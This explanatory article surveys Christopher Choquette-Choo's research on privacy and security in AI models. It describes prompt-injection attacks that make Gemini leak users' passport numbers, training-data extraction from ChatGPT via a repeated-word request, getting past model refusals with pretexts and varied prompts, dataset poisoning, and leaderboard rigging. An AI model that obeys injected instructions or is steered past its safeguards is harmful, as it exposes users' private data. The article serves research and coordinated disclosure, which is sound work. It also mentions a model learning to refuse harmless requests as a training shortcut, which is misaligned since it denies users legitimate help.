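# Christopher Choquette-Choo's views on security and privacy in AI safety

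## Who Choquette-Choo is and what record his views rest on

Christopher A. Choquette-Choo is a machine learning researcher who studies how AI models leak private data and how well they withstand attacks. He works on the Alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Before that, he led privacy and security testing at Google DeepMind for Gemini, Google's main family of large language models (LLMs, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text), and Gemma, a smaller family that anyone can download.

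Developers promise that such models will not repeat the personal data they learned from, or that they will refuse to help criminals. In most of his research, Choquette-Choo examines whether promises like these hold when someone is trying to break them. He has published this research almost entirely with coauthors, so it takes some care to say which views are his.

### Career

Choquette-Choo studied Engineering Science at the University of Toronto, majoring in robotics, according to *Christopher Choquette-Choo*, a profile from the scholarship programme Schulich Leaders. As a student he joined the CleverHans Lab, a research group at Toronto's Vector Institute. The lab's page on him, also titled *Christopher Choquette-Choo*, lists four papers, all written with the security researcher Nicolas Papernot. They cover joint training on confidential data, watermarks that expose a stolen model, ways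 to prove that someone trained a model, and deleting data from a model after training.

He joined Google as an AI Resident in autumn 2020 and became a research scientist, first at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind. MATS's *Christopher Choquette Choo*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, credits him with leading "privacy and security evals" for Google's frontier models, the most capable ones it was building. He claimed more in a 2024 version of his personal website, *Christopher A. Choquette-Choo*, where he wrote that his work "has directly enabled several SOTA LLMs to be released" (SOTA means state of the art) and named Gemini, Gemma, the older PaLM 2 and Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. This is an employee's description of his own contribution, and the MATS profile follows his site's wording too closely to count as independent support. It is still evidence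 of how he sees the job, since he presents testing as work that lets a release go ahead and mentions no case in which a test held one back.

At OpenAI he joined the Alignment team, which has a broader focus. OpenAI says the team aims to build general methods for making models follow human intent, and has recently worked on training models to confess their shortcomings. The MATS profile still lists his focus as memorization, privacy and security harms.

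### The basic terms

An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. A hospital trains a text model on a million letters, one of which contains the sentence "Mr Okafor's door code is 4417."

A model memorizes particular training text when it stores the text closely enough that someone can reproduce it. If some prompt makes the hospital's model print that sentence, the model has memorized it. In *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, a blog post for general readers, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020) point out that deep learning models memorize some of their training data as a side effect, so an organisation that deletes a person's file may still hold part of it inside a model.

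Training-data extraction means recovering memorized text by querying the model. An outsider types the first half of the sentence, and the model completes it with 4417. A single correct answer could be luck, since there are only 10,000 four-digit codes, so a careful test also estimates how often the model would have produced the right code if it had not been trained on the letter.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the outsider had a copy of the letter, they could measure how confidently the model predicts its wording and compare that with the model's confidence on similar letters from elsewhere. Unusually high confidence suggests that the hospital trained the model on this letter, which would reveal that Mr Okafor was a patient there even if the model never produced any text about him.

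Whether the hospital's model is "secure" depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker might be an outsider who wants the door code, knows the patient's name and can only send questions, or a contractor who has a copy of the model's files. A defence that stops the outsider may not stop the contractor.

The hospital then adds an output filter, a component outside the model that blocks certain outputs before the user sees them. This one blocks any four digits in a row. The old question no longer works, but an attacker who knows about the filter can ask for the digits as words. If the hospital tests only the old question, it might report the problem as solved. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Such attacks are the reason for worst-case evaluation, which judges a system by what a capable attacker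 can achieve. If 9,999 phrasings of the question fail and one succeeds, the system is 99.99% safe on average, but the attacker still gets the code.

Other attacks use what the model reads. Data poisoning alters the training data to change the resulting model, for example by adding forged letters to the archive. Prompt injection places hostile instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as an incoming email that tells the hospital's assistant to forward patient files. Developers address this partly with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks how far a model should trust system, developer, user and tool instructions when they conflict, with text inside an email ranked lowest.

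If Mr Okafor asks the hospital to delete his letter, the hospital may try machine unlearning. The term covers both removal, which takes the data's influence out of the model, and suppression, which keeps the content out of the model's outputs. The digit filter only suppresses the code. If an outside researcher finds the leak, coordinated disclosure means telling the hospital before publishing, usually with a deadline.

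### Differential privacy

Filters put no number on how much one person's record can affect a model. Differential privacy does. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change what a training procedure outputs, and several of the papers on which Choquette-Choo is first author are about achieving it at a lower cost in accuracy. Write M for a training procedure that involves some randomness, D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible results. The guarantee is

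Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and it has to hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S. A small ε (epsilon) means that the two probabilities must lie close together. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, D′ is the hospital's archive without Mr Okafor's letter, and S is the set of models that answer 4417 when someone asks for his code. Without the letter, a model would be right only by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With the letter, the probability is at most 2.718 × 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 0.00027. This is roughly 1 in 3,700, which is higher but still close to a guess. The same ε limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 73% sure that the letter was in the data, since e/(1 + e) is about 0.73.

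However, the guarantee covers only one record at a time. If the code appears in ten letters, the effective ε for all ten together is 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the upper limit on the probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, though the model may still not reveal the code.

At the other extreme, ε and δ are both zero, and changing one record cannot change the distribution of trained models at all. The distribution would therefore stay the same even if every record were replaced, one at a time, so the model cannot have learned anything from the data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use this to distinguish differential privacy from their strict definition of unlearning, which requires the model after deletion to follow the same distribution as a model retrained without the deleted data. Meeting that definition through differential privacy alone would require ε = 0, which would make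 the model useless.

In practice, developers limit how far each contribution can move the model and add random noise during training. The usual method, DP-SGD, draws fresh noise at every step. Choquette-Choo has worked mainly on an alternative, DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across steps so that some of it cancels out. He writes on his site that one of the papers he led shows DP-FTRL to be "strictly better than DP-SGD".

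Google has put DP-FTRL into use. According to the abstract of a 2023 paper he co-wrote, listed on his Google Research profile, *Christopher A. Choquette-Choo*, more than twenty Gboard language models have been deployed with formal privacy guarantees, and all future neural language models for the keyboard must have them. The paper gives the guarantees on a related scale, with a parameter ρ (rho) between 0.2 and 2, which by the standard conversion is an ε of roughly 3.5 to 12.5 when δ is one in a million. These figures are upper limits on leakage, and an actual attack may extract far less, so researchers also have to attack the model to find out what really leaks.

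### Two senses of security

So far the attacker's target has been the model or the data inside it. Security can also mean limiting what a criminal can do with the model as a tool. A model could be excellent in one sense and poor in the other. The hospital's model, for example, might leak none of the letters and still write convincing fraud emails.

Most of Choquette-Choo's work belongs to the first sense. The main exception is *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the economics of cybercrime. According to the paper, attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable victim, such as a bank, and running one generic attack against millions of people. Ordinary people have been fairly safe from tailored attacks because tailoring takes human labour. The paper models the value of an attack as the profit per victim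 times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack.

If a flaw costs $1,000 to find and each victim yields 50 cents, an attacker needs more than 2,000 victims to make a profit. If a language model cuts the cost to $100, or raises the yield to $5 by identifying what each victim would pay most to protect, the attacker needs only a little over 200. It then becomes worth attacking software with few users, and ordinary people. The model doesn't have to be reliable either. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, the attacker loses about 10% of the value, whereas the same error rate would rule it out for many legitimate uses.

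The main demonstration used the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages to and from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The researchers then gave a stronger model all of one employee's mail at a time and asked it to describe the employee's correspondents. From hints scattered across many messages, it correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer would look for this kind of information, which a keyword search would miss.

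The emails are more than twenty years old, and Choquette-Choo and his co-authors warn against reading much into the password counts, because people no longer send passwords by email so freely. Finding one affair in 150 mailboxes shows that the inference is possible, but not how often it would be wrong. The main obstacle was cost. The conventional scan cost $1.50, the password search by language model $60 to $100, and the search for compromising relationships several thousand dollars. In another test, they had a model review 200 little-used browser extensions for $270. It flagged 54, and they confirmed 19 of the flaws by hand, three of them severe. They judged that nearly all of this was still too expensive for criminals in May 2025. Their argument depends more on the trend in prices than on any single result. They expected the attacks to become affordable because the price of a given level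 of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 over three years.

Choquette-Choo is fifth of the paper's eight authors, and its list of contributions credits him with one experiment. He tested whether a model could act as a victim on a social media site if an attacker already controlled the victim's computer. On a Facebook test account, the model read messages, viewed images and sent a message, using each of three technical methods. This matters because many defences look for stolen login credentials being used on another machine, and in this attack the credentials never leave the victim's computer. The experiment used one site and a test account, so it shows that the attack is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it would work in practice.

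For a test on scanned government documents, Carlini and colleagues had to get past the model's refusals, and a simple pretext was enough for all but 1,067 of 83,741 pages. The two senses of security are connected here, because a weak defence of the model made it easier to misuse. Most of the remedies Carlini and colleagues suggest are outside the model, such as software that detects bulk searches through personal files or spots programs running a language model on someone's device. They concede that monitoring by companies of how customers use their models does nothing about criminals who run a downloadable model themselves.

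### How directly the record speaks for him

Most of the record has no contributions list like the one in that paper, so a reader has to judge from the form of each text how far it reflects Choquette-Choo's own views.

His one-line comments on his site are the most direct evidence of his views. About a paper that extracted training data from ChatGPT, he writes that aligned models in public use can give "a false-sense of privacy". About another, he writes that protecting privacy means considering both the model and the entire system around it. He wrote these comments by himself, and they show what he thinks each paper is for. But nearly all of them begin with "we", and they state a result without arguing for it. On the current version of the site, his whole comment on the cybercrime paper is "LLMs can make security exploits worse."

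Papers and posts that he led come next, including the 2020 post on unlearning and a 2021 paper on membership inference. Readers can reasonably attribute their main arguments to him and his co-authors. Author order is only a rough guide to how much he contributed. He is seventh of eight names on a paper about filters that block word-for-word copying, but his site lists the second to seventh names as equal contributors in random order.

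Choquette-Choo's name on a paper with many authors shows that he was willing to sign its argument, but it doesn't show that he thought of it or would defend every line. ML Anthology, a publication index, lists him second of 37 authors on a paper about unlearning and policy. Being listed second suggests that he contributed a lot, but a text with 37 authors probably contains compromises.

Company reports on Gemini and Gemma are the weakest evidence of his opinions, because they present Google's position on models it was releasing. They can show what kind of testing took place in the area he led, but not whether he thought it was enough.

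This assessment leaves out some of his public statements. It does not use his posts on X or the post about leaving Google DeepMind that his current site links to. It also does not use two talks, one on adversarial machine learning at the REWORK Responsible AI Summit in 2019 and one on privacy in production systems at MLOps World. His site says there is no public video of the MLOps World talk. The titles of the talks give their subjects but not the positions he took.

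On his site, in his professional profiles and in the works described above, he does not say whether AI could cause human extinction, whether companies should pause the training of more capable models, or how governments should regulate frontier models. He may have addressed these major AI safety questions elsewhere. His move to an alignment team does not show what he thinks about them, since people with very different answers work on such teams. When he does touch on law, as in the 2020 post, he addresses the narrower question of what a company owes to people who ask it to delete their data.

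## Tests of models and defences against an attacker who adapts

Choquette-Choo's most consistent position is that developers should judge a defence by how well it holds up against an attacker who knows about it. He has made versions of this argument since 2020 in co-authored papers on image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents. On his website, he introduces the earliest of these papers with the question "What defenses properly defend against all membership inference threats?" The word "all" matters because the inventors of several defences had reported success against the attacks of the day, which took no account of the defences.

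### Hiding the confidence scores

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier usually returns a label, such as "cat", and a confidence score for each possible label. Earlier membership inference attacks looked for unusually high confidence, so several defences scrambled the scores. One of them, MemGuard, adds noise to the scores but never changes the label.

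However, the label leaks information too. Classifiers make fewer mistakes on examples they trained on, so an attacker can simply guess that every correctly labelled example was in the training data and every mislabelled one was not. If half the examples are members, the attacker will be right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

A model that gets 100% of its training images right and 60% of new ones would give the attacker 70% accuracy from the labels alone.

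Choquette-Choo and his co-authors improved on this by asking for the label many times. The attacker shifts or rotates an image, or adds noise to it, and records how much change it takes to flip the label. Training examples usually take more, because they lie further from the boundary between categories. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, ranking examples by their distance from the boundary gives the same order as ranking them by confidence score. The score for an input x is σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned numbers and σ is a curve that always rises. The distance is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, so it rises with the score.

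The researchers expected roughly the same to hold for deep networks, and it did. On a set of Texas hospital records, MemGuard cut the accuracy of the older, score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, the same as random guessing. The label-only attack was right 80.3% of the time with or without MemGuard. For images, about 2,500 queries per example were enough for the label-only attack to match the score-based one, at a cost of about 25 cents.

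MemGuard's creators could have spotted the problem by comparing the score-based attack with a simpler one. On the hospital records, guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model classified it correctly was right 73.9% of the time. The score-based attack was right only 50.0% of the time, so it was failing to use information that the model still revealed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely.

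Differential privacy and strong L2 regularization, which penalises large weights in the model, were the only defences tested that meaningfully reduced the leak. Both also protected outliers, the unusual records that are easiest to identify. This matters because a defence can protect typical patients and still expose one with a rare disease. But both made the model much less accurate. When the researchers tuned differentially private training to match the accuracy of an undefended model, ε rose above 100, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The best compromise was to take a model trained on other, non-private data and fine-tune it with differential privacy.

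A more familiar remedy, training on shifted copies of each image, increased leakage to an attacker who shifted the images in the same way. This happened even though test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, which should have meant less leakage.

These models were small and fitted their training data very closely, and some were trained on only 2,500 images. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, adds that label-only attacks need many queries and struggle to identify many members without also wrongly flagging non-members. But whatever the size of the leak, MemGuard cannot stop an attack that uses only labels, because it leaves every label unchanged.

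### Failed attacks on chatbots

A weak attack can mislead testers even when nobody has hidden anything. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce toxic language with ARCA and GBDA, two leading automated text attacks of the time. Choquette-Choo is third of the paper's 11 authors. Each attack could alter up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's message. ARCA succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-2, an old model with no safety training. Against Vicuna, which had safety training, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

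To test whether the attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases that they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a word with about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, then gave the two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, the same task. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

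Images were easier to attack than text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly but can change a pixel by a tiny amount, in whatever direction makes a harmful reply more likely. Carlini and colleagues did this to several openly available models that accept both images and text, and got the toxic output they wanted every time. They needed full access to the models' inner workings, so the experiment did not show that an outsider could do the same to a commercial chatbot. They also measured toxicity crudely, by checking only for particular words. In the text experiments, one reply counted as a success even though the model swore and then added that it was joking.

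They conjectured that better text attacks would also work on models with safety training. A month later Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, confirmed this when they published GCG, an automated text attack that succeeded against Vicuna. These models are now long out of date, but researchers can still test any new attack on puzzles with known solutions before drawing conclusions from its failure.

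The paper also connects worst-case testing to existential risk. Some alignment researchers believe that advanced models must be aligned to prevent such a risk. If so, Carlini and colleagues write, an attack that misaligned such a model "even once would be devastating". They do not say whether they accept the premise. On his site, Choquette-Choo makes the narrower point that the text attacks of the time were "not sufficiently powerful to evaluate adversarial alignment".

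### Prompt injection against Gemini

Google DeepMind made this kind of testing part of developing a commercial product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacks its own models. Although Choquette-Choo led privacy and security testing there, he had a limited role in this project. He is ninth of 14 authors and, according to the list of contributions, built one of the defences and gave "high level guidance".

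In the threat model, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that an attacker has written. The attacker wants Gemini to send them private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker cannot see the conversation or change the user's request, but can practise on invented conversations first. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls the function that would leak the right information. The researchers scored each malicious message on conversations the attacker had not practised on, so a high score means a single message would work against many people.

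Google staff found the first successful attacks by hand but could not keep up with new models, so Google automated the work. It had been running its attacks against successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In most of these attacks, a program generates a malicious message, measures how close it came to succeeding and revises it. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three main attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to create.

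The researchers then tried eight defences, one at a time. In the static test, they reused messages developed against the undefended model, and in the adaptive test they developed the messages against the defended model. The table shows how often the best of the three attacks stole a passport number through a calendar invitation.

| Defence | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
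| Special markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own reply | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Second model compares the reply with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Second model compares the reply with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

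In two rows the adaptive attacks did worse, although an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attacks a poor signal to learn from while leaving the model just as vulnerable. A worst-case evaluation should therefore use the higher number in each row. By that standard, the filter for improbable text, which Choquette-Choo built, gave almost no protection. It can catch strings of random characters, but two of the three attacks wrote ordinary English.

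The warning and the check against the user's request held up fairly well. Shi and colleagues caution that both probably work better in this simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra function call, than they would against a more complex attack. Another 2025 paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reports that adaptive attacks broke all eight of the defences it covers.

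Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, paired with replies that ignored the malicious instructions. In a static test of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The improvement was smaller when the attacks could adapt to the new model. The best attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time by email, down from 99.8%, and 94.6% of the time through the calendar, down from 100%. Google had included email attacks in the training but not calendar ones. The success rates of the other two attacks fell further, and the average fall across all three was about 47 percentage points. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive test they "would have incorrectly concluded" that the model was more robust than it was. Adding the warning cut the calendar figure from 94.6% to 6.2%, which supports their case for several layers of defence.

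They also report that the training did no noticeable harm to Gemini's general abilities, citing a high score on a public leaderboard. They do not compare the model with an otherwise identical one without the training, so they could have missed a small decline. More capable models were not automatically more secure. Those that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed malicious instructions better.

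### Training a model to rank its instructions

At OpenAI, Choquette-Choo has worked on using adaptive attacks to train models as well as to test them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) introduces a set of reinforcement learning tasks for teaching models the instruction hierarchy. He is fourth of the paper's 13 authors, after three who contributed equally. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it does well.

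OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists three difficulties with this kind of training. A model may fail because an instruction was too complicated, even if it correctly identified whose instructions took priority. Another model used as the judge may reward the wrong answers. The model in training may also learn a useless shortcut, such as refusing every request that mentions a password.

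Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks simple. A developer might tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", while a user tries to make it write something else. A short program can check the reply, so the training needs no judge. To discourage shortcuts, the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has described as not confidential. A second model writes the conflicting messages during training. It tests each message on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the result, so the attacks become harder as that model improves.

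The researchers applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system instructions included a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

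The perfect score came from a static test, the kind that had made Gemini 2.5 look more secure than it was. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. For most combinations of model and task, the successful attackers split a $510 bounty. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, their success rate fell to 7.1%. In another experiment, an attacking model used reinforcement learning to get steadily better at beating the trained model.

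The training also lowered some scores. On questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. A score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on science and mathematics tests barely changed. OpenAI lists all these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which is hard to reconcile with the two declines. The paper more accurately calls them slight regressions.

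When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average robustness rose a little further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The less helpful model would therefore have looked better to anyone who counted only successful attacks.

### Everyday risk and proof of safety

Tests like these can make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. Shi and colleagues assumed that Gemini always retrieved the malicious message, and they tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. A success rate of 94.6% under those conditions does not measure how often attackers steal passport numbers from Gemini's users. Carlini and colleagues also write that they were mostly not concerned with any practical attacker. Worst-case tests can reveal a weakness, but they cannot prove that a system is safe,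 since an attack may fail only because the testers lacked skill or time.

A large study of membership inference partly answers the charge of exaggeration, because a strong attack made the danger look smaller. Earlier attacks on language models had often done little better than guessing, and as with Vicuna, nobody knew whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this by running LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, on a much larger scale than before. Choquette-Choo is third of the 16 authors.

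LiRA compares how the target model responds to a text with how many reference models respond, some trained on that text and some not. The researchers trained more than 4,000 such models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured success as the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen text from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models trained typically, with a single pass through the data, the result ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 hardly improved it. Repeating the data made more difference, and one model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

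The researchers then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as training data. LiRA had correctly identified 713 of them, but the researchers could not realistically extract any. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A person's text can therefore be vulnerable to membership inference without being easy to extract.

Worst-case testing showed that MemGuard offered no protection against label-only attacks, but it also showed that membership inference against typical language models was fairly weak. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what attacks that need less computation could achieve in this setting. That bound may not hold for attacks invented later, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. An average can also hide a few people at much higher risk, which is why the 2020 paper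 tested outliers separately. However, the version published at NeurIPS, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many of LiRA's decisions about individual texts were "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip", because they depended on randomness in training.

The other objection, that testing cannot prove safety, still stands. For membership inference, differential privacy is an alternative to testing because it limits every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Developers of AI agents have had no such guarantee. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees existed only for small models in toy settings, and that in most cases defences could only make attacks more difficult and expensive.

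## Attacks on systems in public use and how they were disclosed

Choquette-Choo also joined three projects that tested ChatGPT, public training datasets, and a popular chatbot ranking, all of which people already relied on. He led none of the projects. In each case, the researchers told the people who could fix the problem and helped them fix it.

### Training data from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tested ChatGPT with an older attack, which gives a model random snippets of web text to continue. ChatGPT looked unusually private because only 0.02% of the tokens in its output belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

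The researchers then found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped repeating it and produced unrelated text, some of it memorized. To identify the memorized text they needed the training data, which OpenAI keeps secret, so they combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte archive. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the archive exactly. They set that threshold by looking at news articles written after one of the collections was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap ran longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

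For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorized examples in 16.9%. ChatGPT produced memorized text about 150 times as often as under the older attack, or in roughly 3% of its output. The abstract describes that baseline as the model "behaving properly", but the older attack was not ordinary conversation, so the increase is a poor guide to how often ordinary users saw memorized text.

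The archive also missed many outputs that were on the web. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, while only 70 were found in the archive. Choquette-Choo, seventh of the ten authors, helped with this search.

A model's output can also match existing text by chance. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a model on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages from outside it. With 10-token passages, the model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the text it had trained on. The 50-token rule is much stricter, and some of ChatGPT's output, such as an exact bitcoin address, would be almost impossible to produce by chance. But the check against news articles was less rigorous than the matched comparison Cooper and colleagues now recommend.

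According to the list of contributions, Choquette-Choo proposed comparing the attack with a standard test of memorization, in which someone who already has the training data gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it supplies the rest. On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the attack recovered about 35% of the passages that the standard test found, as well as some that the test missed.

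The standard test wrongly suggested that ChatGPT had memorized very little. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they had already extracted. It completed only 3.5% of them, while the sister model completed 75%.

### Patching the attack without fixing the flaw

Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on another paper. On 31 July the team found that the strange output matched public training text, and on 30 August they sent OpenAI a draft. They published on 28 November, after the 90 days that software security researchers commonly allow. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

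By then OpenAI had blocked the attack, at least in ChatGPT. 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that ChatGPT refused the request. The Decoder wrote in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that its reporter had more success with a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which suggests the fix had not reached every copy.

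OpenAI could block the exploit, a request to repeat a word, by training ChatGPT to refuse it or by adding a filter that catches repeated words. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post released with the paper, the team called this "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability". The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized a great deal of text and that a user could make it depart from its usual behaviour. Blocking one request leaves the text in the model, where a different attack may reach it.

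Blocking every version of an attack is harder if nobody knows why it works. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a word repeated many times has the same effect as the marker that separates documents in training, so the model starts afresh as if beginning a new document. Choquette-Choo helped test this on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. Inside that model, the repeated word came to resemble the marker. But LLaMA did not then produce training data, so this can only be part of the explanation.

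Later tests supported the warning about patches. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models such as ChatGPT.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four newer models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which Choquette-Choo did not co-write. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many random variations of the request. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

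Ahmed and colleagues chose books that another model was known to have memorized, but most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

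### Poisoning public datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could really get bad examples into a training set. Most earlier research on data poisoning had assumed this was possible and studied the effects. Choquette-Choo is third of the paper's nine authors. The people at risk were developers who train models on public data and anyone who uses those models.

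Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives different images from those the dataset's maintainer saw.

Their other attack, frontrunning poisoning, exploits datasets built by copying a publicly editable site on a predictable schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers may undo a malicious edit within minutes, but if the edit was made just before the site was copied, it stays in that copy permanently.

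In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers showed that far fewer can be enough by replacing 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the result. They chose images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time, and made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

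Choquette-Choo and his colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They based this on past edits and made none of their own. The estimate doesn't account for limits on rapid editing or bans on abusive users, which would probably stop an attack on that scale.

They also checked whether anyone still downloaded the older datasets by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logging the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried such an attack and found none.

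Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. They proposed that each maintainer publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that developers can discard any image that does not match. Six of the datasets now have these hashes. The researchers also added the check to the downloading tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged.

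For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back long enough for trusted editors to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the flaw before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the copying process.

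A major drawback of the hashes is that they also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who applied the check strictly would lose most of the usable images. This may be one reason why three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

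### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers take the rankings seriously, so a rigged vote could mislead them and their customers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the people who run the site to study how hard it would be to rig the vote.

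The votes are supposed to be fair because voters do not know which model is which. The researchers found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy from the words in its answers. An attacker could therefore consistently vote for or against that model whenever it appeared.

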